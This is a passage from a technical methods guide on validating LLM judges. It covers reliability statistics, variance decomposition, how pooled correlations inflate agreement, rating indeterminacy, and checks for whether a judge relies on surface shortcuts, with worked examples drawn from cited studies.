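| Evaluator | Overall: ICC | Overall: gap from experts | Sustain talk: ICC | Sustain talk: gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | +1.53 | 0.66 | +1.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | +1.93 | 0.38 | +1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | +1.17 | 0.33 | +0.93 |
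| Fable 5 | 0.81 | +1.37 | 0.46 | +0.99 |

All four evaluators were too generous on both measures. On sustain talk, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ICC but the smallest gap from the experts, while GPT-5.5 had the highest ICC and the second-largest gap. The evaluators' explanations often cited a respectful tone and quick planning as strengths, whereas the experts objected to shallow emotional reflection. Rerunning an evaluator can't reveal this kind of preference because it recurs in every run. The 21-judge audit by Norman and colleagues also found high repeatability alongside bias.

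Low ICCs need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave one version of the counselor an overall score of 5 in all 18 ratings, yet it had the lowest ICC for overall quality because its scores hardly varied between sessions. A rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations also suggests that Gemini 3.5 Flash's partnership scores were slightly noisier than Claude Opus 4.8's sustain talk scores (about 0.3 points versus about 0.24), despite a much higher ICC (0.95 versus 0.33).

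Expert ratings are a weak standard for sustain talk, where the ICC for a single expert was only 0.03. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the counselors had few chances to show skill in handling it. On the other four qualities, the single-expert ICC was higher, at 0.20 to 0.26, and averaging eight to ten experts makes the ratings more reliable still.

### Reliability figures that describe the test set

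*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three statistics that psychologists developed for exams. They are tempting because they need only one run and no correct answers. Zhu argues that none of them can isolate the judge's effect on the scores, because all the data come from one judge with one prompt and don't show what a different scorer would have done.

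Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the individual claims. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which measures whether the ten checklist positions tend to rank the answers consistently, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A judge that made no errors would therefore also score about 0.52, so the coefficient should not be read as the judge's reliability.

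In simulations that kept the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally complete to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set got about the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate on a narrower set. The near-tie on the real answers was partly luck, as Zhu acknowledges. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again.

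The two other statistics can be mistaken for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time. The dependability index was 0.60, and it would have been 0.54 for a perfect judge. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for this judge and 0.78 for a perfect one. Even a perfect judge scores below 1 on this measure because it treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance differences between samples as error.

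Zhu therefore objects to the rule in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) that a reliability below 0.7 is a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu approves of varying the prompt, as that paper does, but its reliability coefficient still depends on how much the scored samples differ. The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, so the 4.72% is weak evidence about judges in general. The argument about what the statistics can separate doesn't depend on that number.

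Zhu's remedy is to compute each coefficient on the correct verdicts too, and to report the judge's error rates directly. This judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present, which is far more informative to a user than 0.52. Without correct verdicts, one can reword the instructions and measure how much the scores change. This works even if the judge always gives the same scores under any one wording, but three wordings give only a rough estimate.

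### Splitting the variance into parts

Varying several factors at once lets researchers estimate how much each contributes to the spread of scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Some judges are stricter than others | 16.7% |
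| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Reruns of the same judge on the same essay | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judges are stricter on particular topics | 1.0% |

Little of the variation in scores comes from rerunning the same judge, so averaging reruns helps little. If we treat the 12 judges as a sample of possible judges, these figures imply that a single score has a standard error of about 98 points. Averaging ten runs of one judge would reduce that to 89, while averaging one run from each of three judges would reduce it to 57. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the rerun noise, depending on the judge.

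Anand shows that adding items doesn't remove disagreement between judges either. The aim there was to rank AI systems by their average scores. With a single judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

σ²(systems) / (σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × judges))

where the last term is the variance from judges favoring different systems. On one set of chatbot questions the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current models among them. It rose to 0.99 in a smaller experiment where the judges chose between two answers, so the problem mainly affects ratings on a scale.

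The evidence on how much prompts matter is mixed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three styles of prompt and attributed only a small share of the variance to prompt style. But in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) reworded a question about which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Restructuring its clauses shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other wordings. That result comes from a single pair of plans, and wording can change a close judgment more easily than a clear one. The effect of wording probably needs to be measured separately for each task.

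### When the finding is itself a change in spread

Some studies use a judge to show that a method makes outputs more consistent. For example, a team might report that scores vary less with a new way of writing summaries than with the old one. But the variance of the scores is roughly

*b*² × *V* + *N*

where *V* is the variance in actual quality, *b* is how many points the score rises for each point of quality, and *N* is the judge's own noise. A drop in the total shows a drop in *V* only if *b* and *N* are the same for both methods.

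In a hypothetical example, the variance in quality, *V*, is 2 for both methods. With the old method, *b* is 1 and *N* is 0.5, so the scores have a variance of 2.5. The new method's summaries are better and score near the top of the scale, where the judge separates summaries by smaller margins and gives more consistent scores when it rates the same summary again. If *b* falls to 0.5 and *N* to 0.25, the variance of the scores falls to 0.75. The new method seems to have removed 70% of the variation, although quality varies as much as before.

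The counseling study shows how much this can depend on the judge. These are the standard deviations of the partnership scores for two of the counselors, each covering six sessions and three runs:

| Evaluator | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

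The first counselor looks more consistent under two evaluators and less consistent under two others. A study comparing consistency with only one evaluator could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it used, though Kiuchi and colleagues did not set out to make that comparison.

Compression, a low value of *b*, is also hard to measure. Sunkavalli found that judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this gap would appear with any second scorer, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human marked too harshly.

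To remove that effect, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays, each scored by two human raters, grouped the essays by the first rater's score, and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. The compression remained in two sets, was absent in one, and was reversed in the other, so a value of *b* from one kind of text may not hold for another.

A team that wants to claim greater consistency should therefore rerun the judge equally often on the outputs of both methods and subtract each method's noise from the spread of its scores. The team should also have people score some outputs of varying quality from each method, to check that the judge's scores rise equally steeply with quality. It can then use the Brown–Forsythe test to compare the spread of the items' averages over the runs. If the noise differs between the methods, some of that difference will still affect the test, so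 a bootstrap over items that subtracts the noise in every round is safer.

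## Comparing the judge with human ratings

A judge that separates aligned from mismatched pairs may still rank the aligned summaries in an order that careful readers would reject. Checking this requires human ratings, mostly of aligned pairs, because the judge will usually score those. Human ratings also contain errors, so it's worth measuring how much raters agree with one another before comparing the judge with them.

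### Collecting the ratings

The raters should be people whose judgment the study would rely on if it had no automated judge, such as doctors for summaries of medical records. People who built the judge or designed the study are a poor choice because they expect a particular result. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* lists as a limitation that its two annotators were also its authors.

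*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough setup, which compared 54 language models with human experts in scoring 1,994 answers to questions. Three experts scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The experts first studied worked examples, then had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks. The models did the same task as the experts. If the experts had read whole documents while the models saw only extracts, a disagreement would be weak evidence about how well the models judge.

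Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores, each other's scores or the name of the system that wrote a summary. Each rater should also get the items in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people scored the same 150 items in shuffled order. When every rater scores every item, researchers can tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or from poor summaries. If that costs too much, assigning items to raters at random at least keeps a strict rater from getting all the poor summaries.

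The sample needs poor, middling and good aligned summaries, because a correlation is not very informative if nearly all of them are good. Weaker systems can supply the poor summaries. Another option is to pick equal numbers from each part of the judge's score range, but this overrepresents extreme scores and tends to raise the correlation above its level in ordinary use, so the analysis should weight the items back to their natural proportions.

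Human–human agreement comes next, before anyone looks at the judge's results, and it determines how many raters each item needs. If two single raters correlate at *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If the scores of pairs of raters correlate at an average *r* of 0.6, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.82. That reliability falls to 0.60 if the average *r* is 0.33, and eight raters are then needed to reach 0.80.

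Agreement between human raters is also the standard for the judge, but both must be measured the same way. Suppose single raters correlate at 0.6 with one another and the judge correlates at 0.70 with the average of three raters. A fourth person would also be expected to reach √(0.6 × 0.82), or 0.70, against that average, because averaging removes much of the noise. Comparing the judge's 0.70 with the 0.6 would therefore wrongly suggest that it beats the humans. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with one expert at a time and averaging the three results. They then compared that figure with the experts' average agreement with one another, a kappa of 0.80.

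### Choosing a statistic

The right statistic depends on the form of the ratings and on what the judge's scores are for.

| Situation | Statistic | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of the scores matters | Rank correlation, such as Spearman's | Constant offsets and the size of gaps |
| People and judge use the same few ordered grades | Weighted kappa | Whether the judge is stricter or just noisier |
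| People and judge use the same numeric scale, and the level matters | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | Whether the judge is stricter or just noisier |
| People give yes-or-no labels and the judge gives scores | AUC | Whether any particular cut-off works |

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the judge's ranks match the human ranks. It suits a judge whose scores are used for their order rather than their exact values.

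Kappa measures agreement on categories beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose people call 95 of 100 summaries faithful and a judge calls all 100 faithful. They agree on 95%, but *p*ₑ is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two grades are close. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

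The intraclass correlation appeared earlier as a measure of how well a judge repeats its own scores. The version for absolute agreement adds a term for differences in strictness:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Li and colleagues prefer it to Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line and doesn't change if one rater is always two points stricter. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is 0.45. Of the 54 models they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual experts at least about as well as the experts agreed with one another. That second test is somewhat fragile because it uses the spread of just three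 kappas between human raters to decide what counts as "about as well".

### Percent agreement, kappa and ties

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and found that kappa was much lower than percent agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same answer as the human experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below percent agreement for all 21 judges.

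The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. An agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78 if three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, and 0.70 if there were only two. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out comparisons that the human experts called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where one answer is always preferred, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that chance correction alone would give. Kappa is worth reporting, but it should cover the same items as the agreement percentage.

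The audit also shows that a judge's agreement with one set of labels is a poor guide to its agreement with another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where they mark which answer is correct. Repeatability did not predict agreement either. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench but the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench.

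### Why aligned and mismatched pairs need separate correlations

The correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings can be high across all the pairs in a validation study even when the two agree poorly within the aligned pairs. In the running example, Pearson's *r* is 0.80 over all twelve pairs, which many papers would call strong agreement, but −0.38 among the six aligned pairs.

Pearson's *r* is

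*r* = Σ(*j* − *j̄*)(*h* − *h̄*) / √(Σ(*j* − *j̄*)² × Σ(*h* − *h̄*)²)

where *j* is a judge score, *h* is the human score for the same pair, and the bars mark averages. Each of the three sums splits into a part from differences within each set of pairs and a part from the gap between the two sets.

| Source | Judge × human | Judge squared | Human squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the aligned pairs | −3 | 16 | 4 |
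| Within the mismatched pairs | 3.5 | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Gap between the sets | 81.25 | 52.1 | 126.75 |
| Total | 81.75 | 78.9 | 132.25 |

The correlation is −3/√(16 × 4), or −0.38, in the aligned row and 81.75/√(78.9 × 132.25), or 0.80, in the bottom row. The gap between the two sets contributes 81.25 of the 81.75 in the numerator, because the calculation multiplies the 4.2-point difference between the judge's averages for the two sets by the 6.5-point difference between the human averages.

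The pooled correlation would therefore be high however the judge ranked the aligned summaries. Across every possible ordering of its six aligned scores, the aligned correlation ranges from −0.88 to 0.88, but the pooled correlation stays between 0.76 and 0.90.

More generally, take two sets of equal size, and suppose that the judge and the human readers both separate them by *D* standard deviations but agree on nothing within them. The pooled correlation is then

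*r* = *D*² / (*D*² + 4)

which is 0.80 when *D* is 4 and 0.90 when *D* is 6. So with gross mismatches, a high pooled correlation mostly repeats what the AUC has already shown.

Changing the statistic doesn't help:

| Statistic | All pairs | Aligned | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.80 | −0.38 | 0.87 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.89 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.30 |
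| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.79 | −0.29 | 0.34 |

AUC has the same problem. If a human score of 8 or more counts as "good", the judge's AUC for picking out good pairs is 0.80 over all twelve pairs but 0.38 among the aligned ones. In the mismatched column, correlation and agreement differ because the judge orders the pairs much as the readers do but scores them 1.3 points higher on average. The higher scores lower kappa and the intraclass correlation but not the other two.

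Subtracting each set's average from its scores and then computing a single correlation gives 0.04 here. That is less misleading than 0.80, but it doesn't show that the judge does well on one set and badly on the other. It's better to report the sets separately and treat the aligned figure as the main result. With only six pairs, the −0.38 has a 95% interval from about −0.91 to 0.63, so it illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence of a reversed ranking. Even with 50 aligned pairs, a correlation of 0.50 would have an interval from 0.26 to 0.68.

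The same error can occur whenever a data set combines groups with different averages, such as strong and weak systems or easy and hard topics. Li and colleagues drew their 150 items from six benchmarks. The language models agreed with one another very well across all six combined, but much less on the two benchmarks about open-ended quality. The correlation should be calculated within the kind of group in which people will use the scores. If a judge will choose among answers to one prompt, it should be calculated within each prompt's set of answers.

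### A low correlation where the ratings hardly vary

In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, the judges' prompt displayed another system's verdict, "match" or "non-match". The judges followed the human scores much more closely on non-matching pairs (0.78 to 0.87) than on matching ones (0.23 to 0.41). The rank correlations pooled over all 102 pairs do not show this difference. They were 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7.

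The paper considers whether the displayed verdict swayed the judges, but says these figures can't establish that because the human scores for matching pairs hardly varied and both subsets are small. The task also differs slightly from the running example, because the judges rated whether the displayed verdict was justified. A correct "non-match" therefore deserved a high score too, so the two groups' scores may have been closer together than those of aligned and mismatched summaries.

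Low variation in the items' quality can greatly reduce the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings. Suppose human ratings are perfectly accurate and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the items' quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 0.95. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

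A low correlation can come from a poor judge or from items with a narrow range of human scores, and the size of the errors in points helps to tell which. In the running example, the human scores for aligned pairs range only from 7 to 9, so a low correlation was likely. But the judge's scores also differ from the readers' by 1.7 points on average, and summary 6 accounts for half of the total error. The disagreement on that summary is real, and someone should reread the document to see which score is right.

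### The same ranking with a different gap

People often use judges to measure how much better one system is than another, and a correlation can't show whether the judge gets that difference right. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, checked this for decompiled code. A decompiler turns a finished program back into rough code with names like "iVar1", and a language model rewrites that code with descriptive names and comments. Another language model scored both versions from 1 to 5, and a human volunteer who didn't know the hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

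| Criterion | Human gap | Judge gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural clarity | 0.60 | 1.35 | 0.37 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 0.77 |
| Clarity of names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 0.84 |
| Usefulness of comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 0.91 |

Each gap is the average score for rewritten code minus the average for rough code. For overall usefulness, both raters clearly preferred the rewritten versions, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times the volunteer's. Most of the difference came from the scores for the rough code, which averaged 1.30 from the judge and 3.00 from the volunteer. The rewritten code averaged 4.75 from the judge and 4.25 from the volunteer.

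The correlations in the last column pool rough and rewritten code, so they have the pooling error too. They rise with the human gap, as you would expect if the gap produced much of the agreement. They don't show whether the judge and the volunteer agreed on which rewritten functions were better.

Asjad concludes that researchers should calibrate judges on the size of an effect as well as on ranking. If the volunteer is closer to the truth, studies that use such a judge to compare rewritten code with rough code overstate the improvement. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering, who gave the same score only 25% of the time when rating four of the pairs again. The factor of 2.8 may be wrong, though the judge's gap was larger on all four criteria and in 17 of the 20 pairs. In the running example, the judge's gap is smaller than the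 readers', at 4.2 points compared with 6.5.

### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Sometimes a judge disagrees with a person because the question has no single right answer. Suppose a document reports that a flood left a bridge unusable, and a summary says the flood destroyed it. A reader could reasonably answer "faithful" or "not faithful", depending on how strictly they read the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because the same rater may find both answers acceptable.

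Making raters choose one answer hides this, and it can favor the wrong judge. Suppose 30 of 100 summaries are like the one about the bridge, and the other 70 are clear cases. On the 30, people tend to answer "faithful" when they have to choose. Judge A also rates both answers acceptable on these but always picks "not faithful", and it is right about all 70 clear cases. Judge B picks "faithful" on the 30 and is wrong about 20 of the clear cases. B agrees with people on 80 summaries and A on only 70, although A makes no real mistakes. Someone who wants to discard every doubtful summary would be much better off with A.

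Guerdan and colleagues studied eight language models on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared single answers. But when they counted every answer that a rater would accept, Claude's decisions matched the human ones 30% less well than Mistral's. The 30% depends partly on an assumption about how often people who picked one answer would also have accepted the other, because the human data contained only single answers. The researchers tried a range of values taken from the language models' behavior.

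Their preferred remedy is to specify the task fully, for example by adding a "maybe" option and clearly telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they find acceptable. Researchers can then compare the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the judge's runs that do. When single-answer ratings already existed, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments.

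### When raters reward the wrong things

Human ratings can also be consistent but measure the wrong quality. This is usually hard to detect because there is nothing better to check the ratings against. Forecasting is an exception because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a tournament in which people gave probabilities for world events and explained their reasoning. Other forecasters who had already worked on the same questions rated how useful the explanations were from 1 to 5.

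The raters agreed only weakly with each other (average kappa 0.24, average correlation 0.33). But each of the 5,190 explanations had about 11 ratings on average, so by the formula for *k* raters, the average ratings should have a reliability of roughly 0.85. Noise alone therefore can't explain why they correlated at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy.

The human ratings partly reflected length. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating and at −0.03 with accuracy. Once other features were taken into account, raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of a poor forecast in the same kind of analysis. But they tended to reward concrete, factual reasoning and to mark down gut feeling, and both tendencies were in line with accuracy.

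Karvetski and colleagues built a score from a language model's ratings of 60 reasoning patterns, and it did better, with a correlation of 0.23. But the model had two advantages. The researchers had fitted its score to accuracy in earlier seasons, whereas the people were applying a checklist for good reasoning. The model also saw the forecast itself, while the people saw only the explanation. The accuracy of a single forecast depends heavily on luck, so no method could have reached a very high correlation.

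The human ratings did better in a second study with different questions and raters. Ratings of an explanation's helpfulness correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the model-based score's 0.16. The model-based score was still better at identifying accurate forecasters over many questions (0.46 against 0.33). So the earlier 0.07 doesn't describe human raters in general, and the checklist may partly explain it.

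In the tournament, though, agreement with the raters would have been poor evidence that a judge of forecasting explanations worked, because the square root of an explanation's word count would have correlated with their average ratings at 0.62.

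## Checking that the judge is not using a shortcut

Human raters can reward length instead of accuracy, and automated judges can rely on similar cues. A faithfulness judge could separate matched from mismatched pairs just by counting shared words, because a summary usually repeats names and numbers from its own document. It could also compare topics, such as when one text is about a flood and the other about football. Length may be enough to identify mismatched summaries made by deleting sentences, and odd wording may reveal those made by inserting a false claim.

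The shortcuts a judge can use depend on how the pairs are built. In a full derangement, the matched and mismatched sets contain the same texts, so the length or style of a single text can't distinguish the sets. Word overlap still can, because it depends on both texts in a pair. If the mismatched pairs are made by editing summaries to spoil them, cues in a single text can also distinguish the sets, because the spoiled summaries appear only in mismatched pairs.

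There are five checks for such shortcuts. Each has a result that should stop the validation until someone builds a better test or changes the judge.

### Run a surface-only baseline

A surface-only baseline is a simple scorer that uses only cues such as length or shared words. It runs on the same pairs as the judge. For example, suppose a program counts the words that each of the six summaries shares with a document, ignoring common words like "the". The counts are invented.

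| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with its own document | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Words shared with the next document | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The program wins 35 of the 36 comparisons and ties one, for an AUC of 0.986. The judge's AUC is 0.958, so this test gives no evidence that the judge does more than count words.

Chen and colleagues recommend three baselines: one that uses only length, one that uses surface features such as punctuation, formatting and hedging words, and one that tries to predict how each item was produced, for example which model wrote it. They compare each baseline with a version trained on shuffled labels to see how well it would do by chance. The baseline should also receive the items in the same arrangement as the judge, because a baseline that scores one answer at a time can miss a cue such as "the shorter of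 the two is usually right". With answers side by side, surface form alone was enough to reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in public test sets for judges.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, used a baseline to choose how to build their negatives. Their task is to decide whether a set of passages contains everything needed to answer a question that takes two steps. Their surface-only classifier read word overlap, length and near-duplicate passages:

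| How they spoiled the passages | AUC of the surface-only classifier |
|---|---|
| Removed all the supporting passages | 0.959 |
| Removed one step | 0.922 |
| Replaced a name in one passage | 0.568 |

They had set a limit of 0.65 in advance, so they used name replacement. They had first got a figure of 0.608 because a mistake in grouping related questions put similar questions in both the training and test data.

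If the baseline exceeds such a limit, or the judge doesn't clearly beat it, the validation should stop. The usual fix is a harder mismatch, such as a document on the same topic. But a low baseline score rules out only the cues that baseline uses, and a different baseline later did far better on ChainCheck's name replacements.

### Hide the source or the artifact

The next check is to run the judge itself with one input missing. When the mismatched pairs come from a derangement, this can reveal only the leaked labels discussed earlier. It is more informative when the bad summaries are edited versions of good ones or contain natural errors that people have marked.

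*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested three judges with and without the source documents, using 1,100 claims that people had checked against those documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, and guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, so most of their accuracy above chance depended on the documents.

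On two other data sets, hiding the source made little difference. Balanced accuracy on dialogues was 0.614 without the source and 0.639 with it, and on summaries of long documents it was 0.689 without and 0.700 with. If scores barely fall when the source is hidden, the validation should stop, because the scores are weak evidence of how well the judge compares summaries with their sources. Without this check, a reader could take the 0.700 as evidence that the judge was moderately good at that comparison.

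Giving the judge the wrong source is a useful additional test. On answers written from retrieved passages, the judge found 61% of the marked errors with no source and 76% with another item's source. False complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so counting only the errors found would have made an irrelevant document look helpful. With the right source, the judge found 92% of the errors and made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer.

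Judges can agree fairly well while missing a document they need, so agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy here. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement coefficient fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners, who had both documents, reached only 0.36.

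Hiding the artifact works the same way and matters most when the edits are in the source. If a judge can tell original documents from altered ones without seeing the summary, it is probably reacting to the alterations.

### Add an edited pair that is still correct

A judge may give an edited pair a low score because the pair is now wrong or because the text looks edited. To tell these two causes apart, one can make a similar edit that leaves the pair correct.

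ChainCheck does this with questions that take two steps. An invented example is "Where was the composer of *Lantern* born?" One passage names the composer, and another gives the composer's birthplace. The composer's name is the bridge between them.

| Version | Earlier passage | Later passage | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | Ada Morel composed *Lantern* | Ada Morel was born in Chile | Intact |
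| B: consistent edit | Ines Falk composed *Lantern* | Ines Falk was born in Chile | Intact |
| C: no edit | Cannot be built | Cannot be built | Broken |
| D: chain-breaking edit | Ada Morel composed *Lantern* | Ines Falk was born in Chile | Broken |

Version C would have a broken chain and no edit, but the chain can't be broken without an edit. Deleting a passage comes closest, though it also reduces the word overlap with the question, which the judge could use as a cue.

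The ordinary test compares A with D, which differ in both the chain and the editing. ChainCheck adds three contrasts:

Chain effect = AUC(B > D) − 0.5

Edit effect = AUC(A > B) − 0.5

Selectivity = chain effect − |edit effect|

Each AUC is a within-item comparison, with ties counting one half. Suppose a judge gives four items these invented scores:

| Item | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
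| 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

A beats D every time, so the ordinary AUC is 1.0. B beats D twice, ties once and loses once, which gives an AUC of 0.625 and a chain effect of 0.125. A beats B three times and ties once, which gives an AUC of 0.875 and an edit effect of 0.375. Selectivity is −0.25, so the judge responds more to editing than to broken chains, despite its perfect ordinary AUC.

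Han and colleagues found this pattern in real systems. The table compares two of them, a probe and a judge, that both use the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The probe is a small classifier trained to separate A from D from the model's internal activations. The judge is the model itself, asked a yes-or-no question without extra training.

| Data set | System | Ordinary AUC | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
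|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, 324 items | Probe | 0.968 | −0.025 | 0.438 | −0.463 |
| MuSiQue, 324 items | Judge | 0.889 | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.210 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 295 items | Probe | 0.993 | 0.303 | 0.381 | −0.078 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 295 items | Judge | 0.905 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| HotpotQA, 2,276 items | Probe | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 |
| HotpotQA, 2,276 items | Judge | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |

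On MuSiQue, the probe had the higher ordinary AUC but no detectable chain effect. After seeing those results, the researchers predicted that every trained system would respond more to edits than to broken chains, and that the untrained judge would do the reverse. Both predictions held on 122 more MuSiQue items. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only the prediction about the judge held.

Many items in these sets shared documents, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated items would. In the 2WikiMultiHopQA set, one group of connected items made up 76% of the records. Neither prediction held on the HotpotQA set, where no items shared documents. One of the six trained systems was not clearly dominated by edits, and the interval for the judge's selectivity included zero (−0.007 to 0.042). Three of four judges from other model families had clearly positive selectivity on that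 set, so this judge's result doesn't show that judges in general ignore the chain.

### What a scorer can do without the chain

On 2,214 of the HotpotQA items, the researchers also tried a scorer that isn't given the chain. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of each passage's wording separately, so it can't detect whether two passages fit together. Its ordinary AUC was 0.997, probably because an unexpected name lowers a passage's probability. The surface-only classifier had reached only 0.568 on MuSiQue name replacements because it relied on features such as word overlap with the question, which the replacements hardly change.

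A further control cancels cues that lie within single passages. It uses two replacement names and combines the edited passages so that each appears once in an intact set and once in a broken one. The statistic is the average win rate of intact over broken sets, minus 0.5. Any scorer that just adds up separate scores for the passages gets exactly 0, as the probability scorer did. The 11 systems under test scored between 0.308 and 0.484, so they respond to whether the passages fit together. But a program that only checks whether the two names match reached the maximum of 0.5, so the control shows that the systems are sensitive to matching names, not that they reason.

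The contrasts have other weaknesses. B changes two passages and D only one, so a system that reacts to the number of edits will score B too low and appear to ignore the chain. When Han and colleagues edited both passages in D as well, the probe's chain effect on the 122 MuSiQue items rose from −0.205 to 0.180. Without version C, researchers also can't measure the effect of a broken chain in unedited text. No person checked whether the edited passages read naturally. All the trained systems used the same base model. The HotpotQA items are not public, so outsiders can't reproduce the failed replication.

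Even the consistent edit needs checking, because it can change how the earlier passage overlaps with the question. This happened in 125 of 463 candidates in the MuSiQue test set, and an automatic check removed them. The scoring software also affected results: grouping the items into different batches changed one judge's score for one record by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a judge that scores summaries, the consistent edit would change a name in both the document and the summary, and the damaging edit would change it only in the summary. If both edits lower scores by about the same amount, the validation should stop. The judge may still notice real errors, but a high ordinary AUC can't show that it does.

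### Try identical and empty inputs

A judge that compares two answers should declare a tie when the answers are identical. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark.

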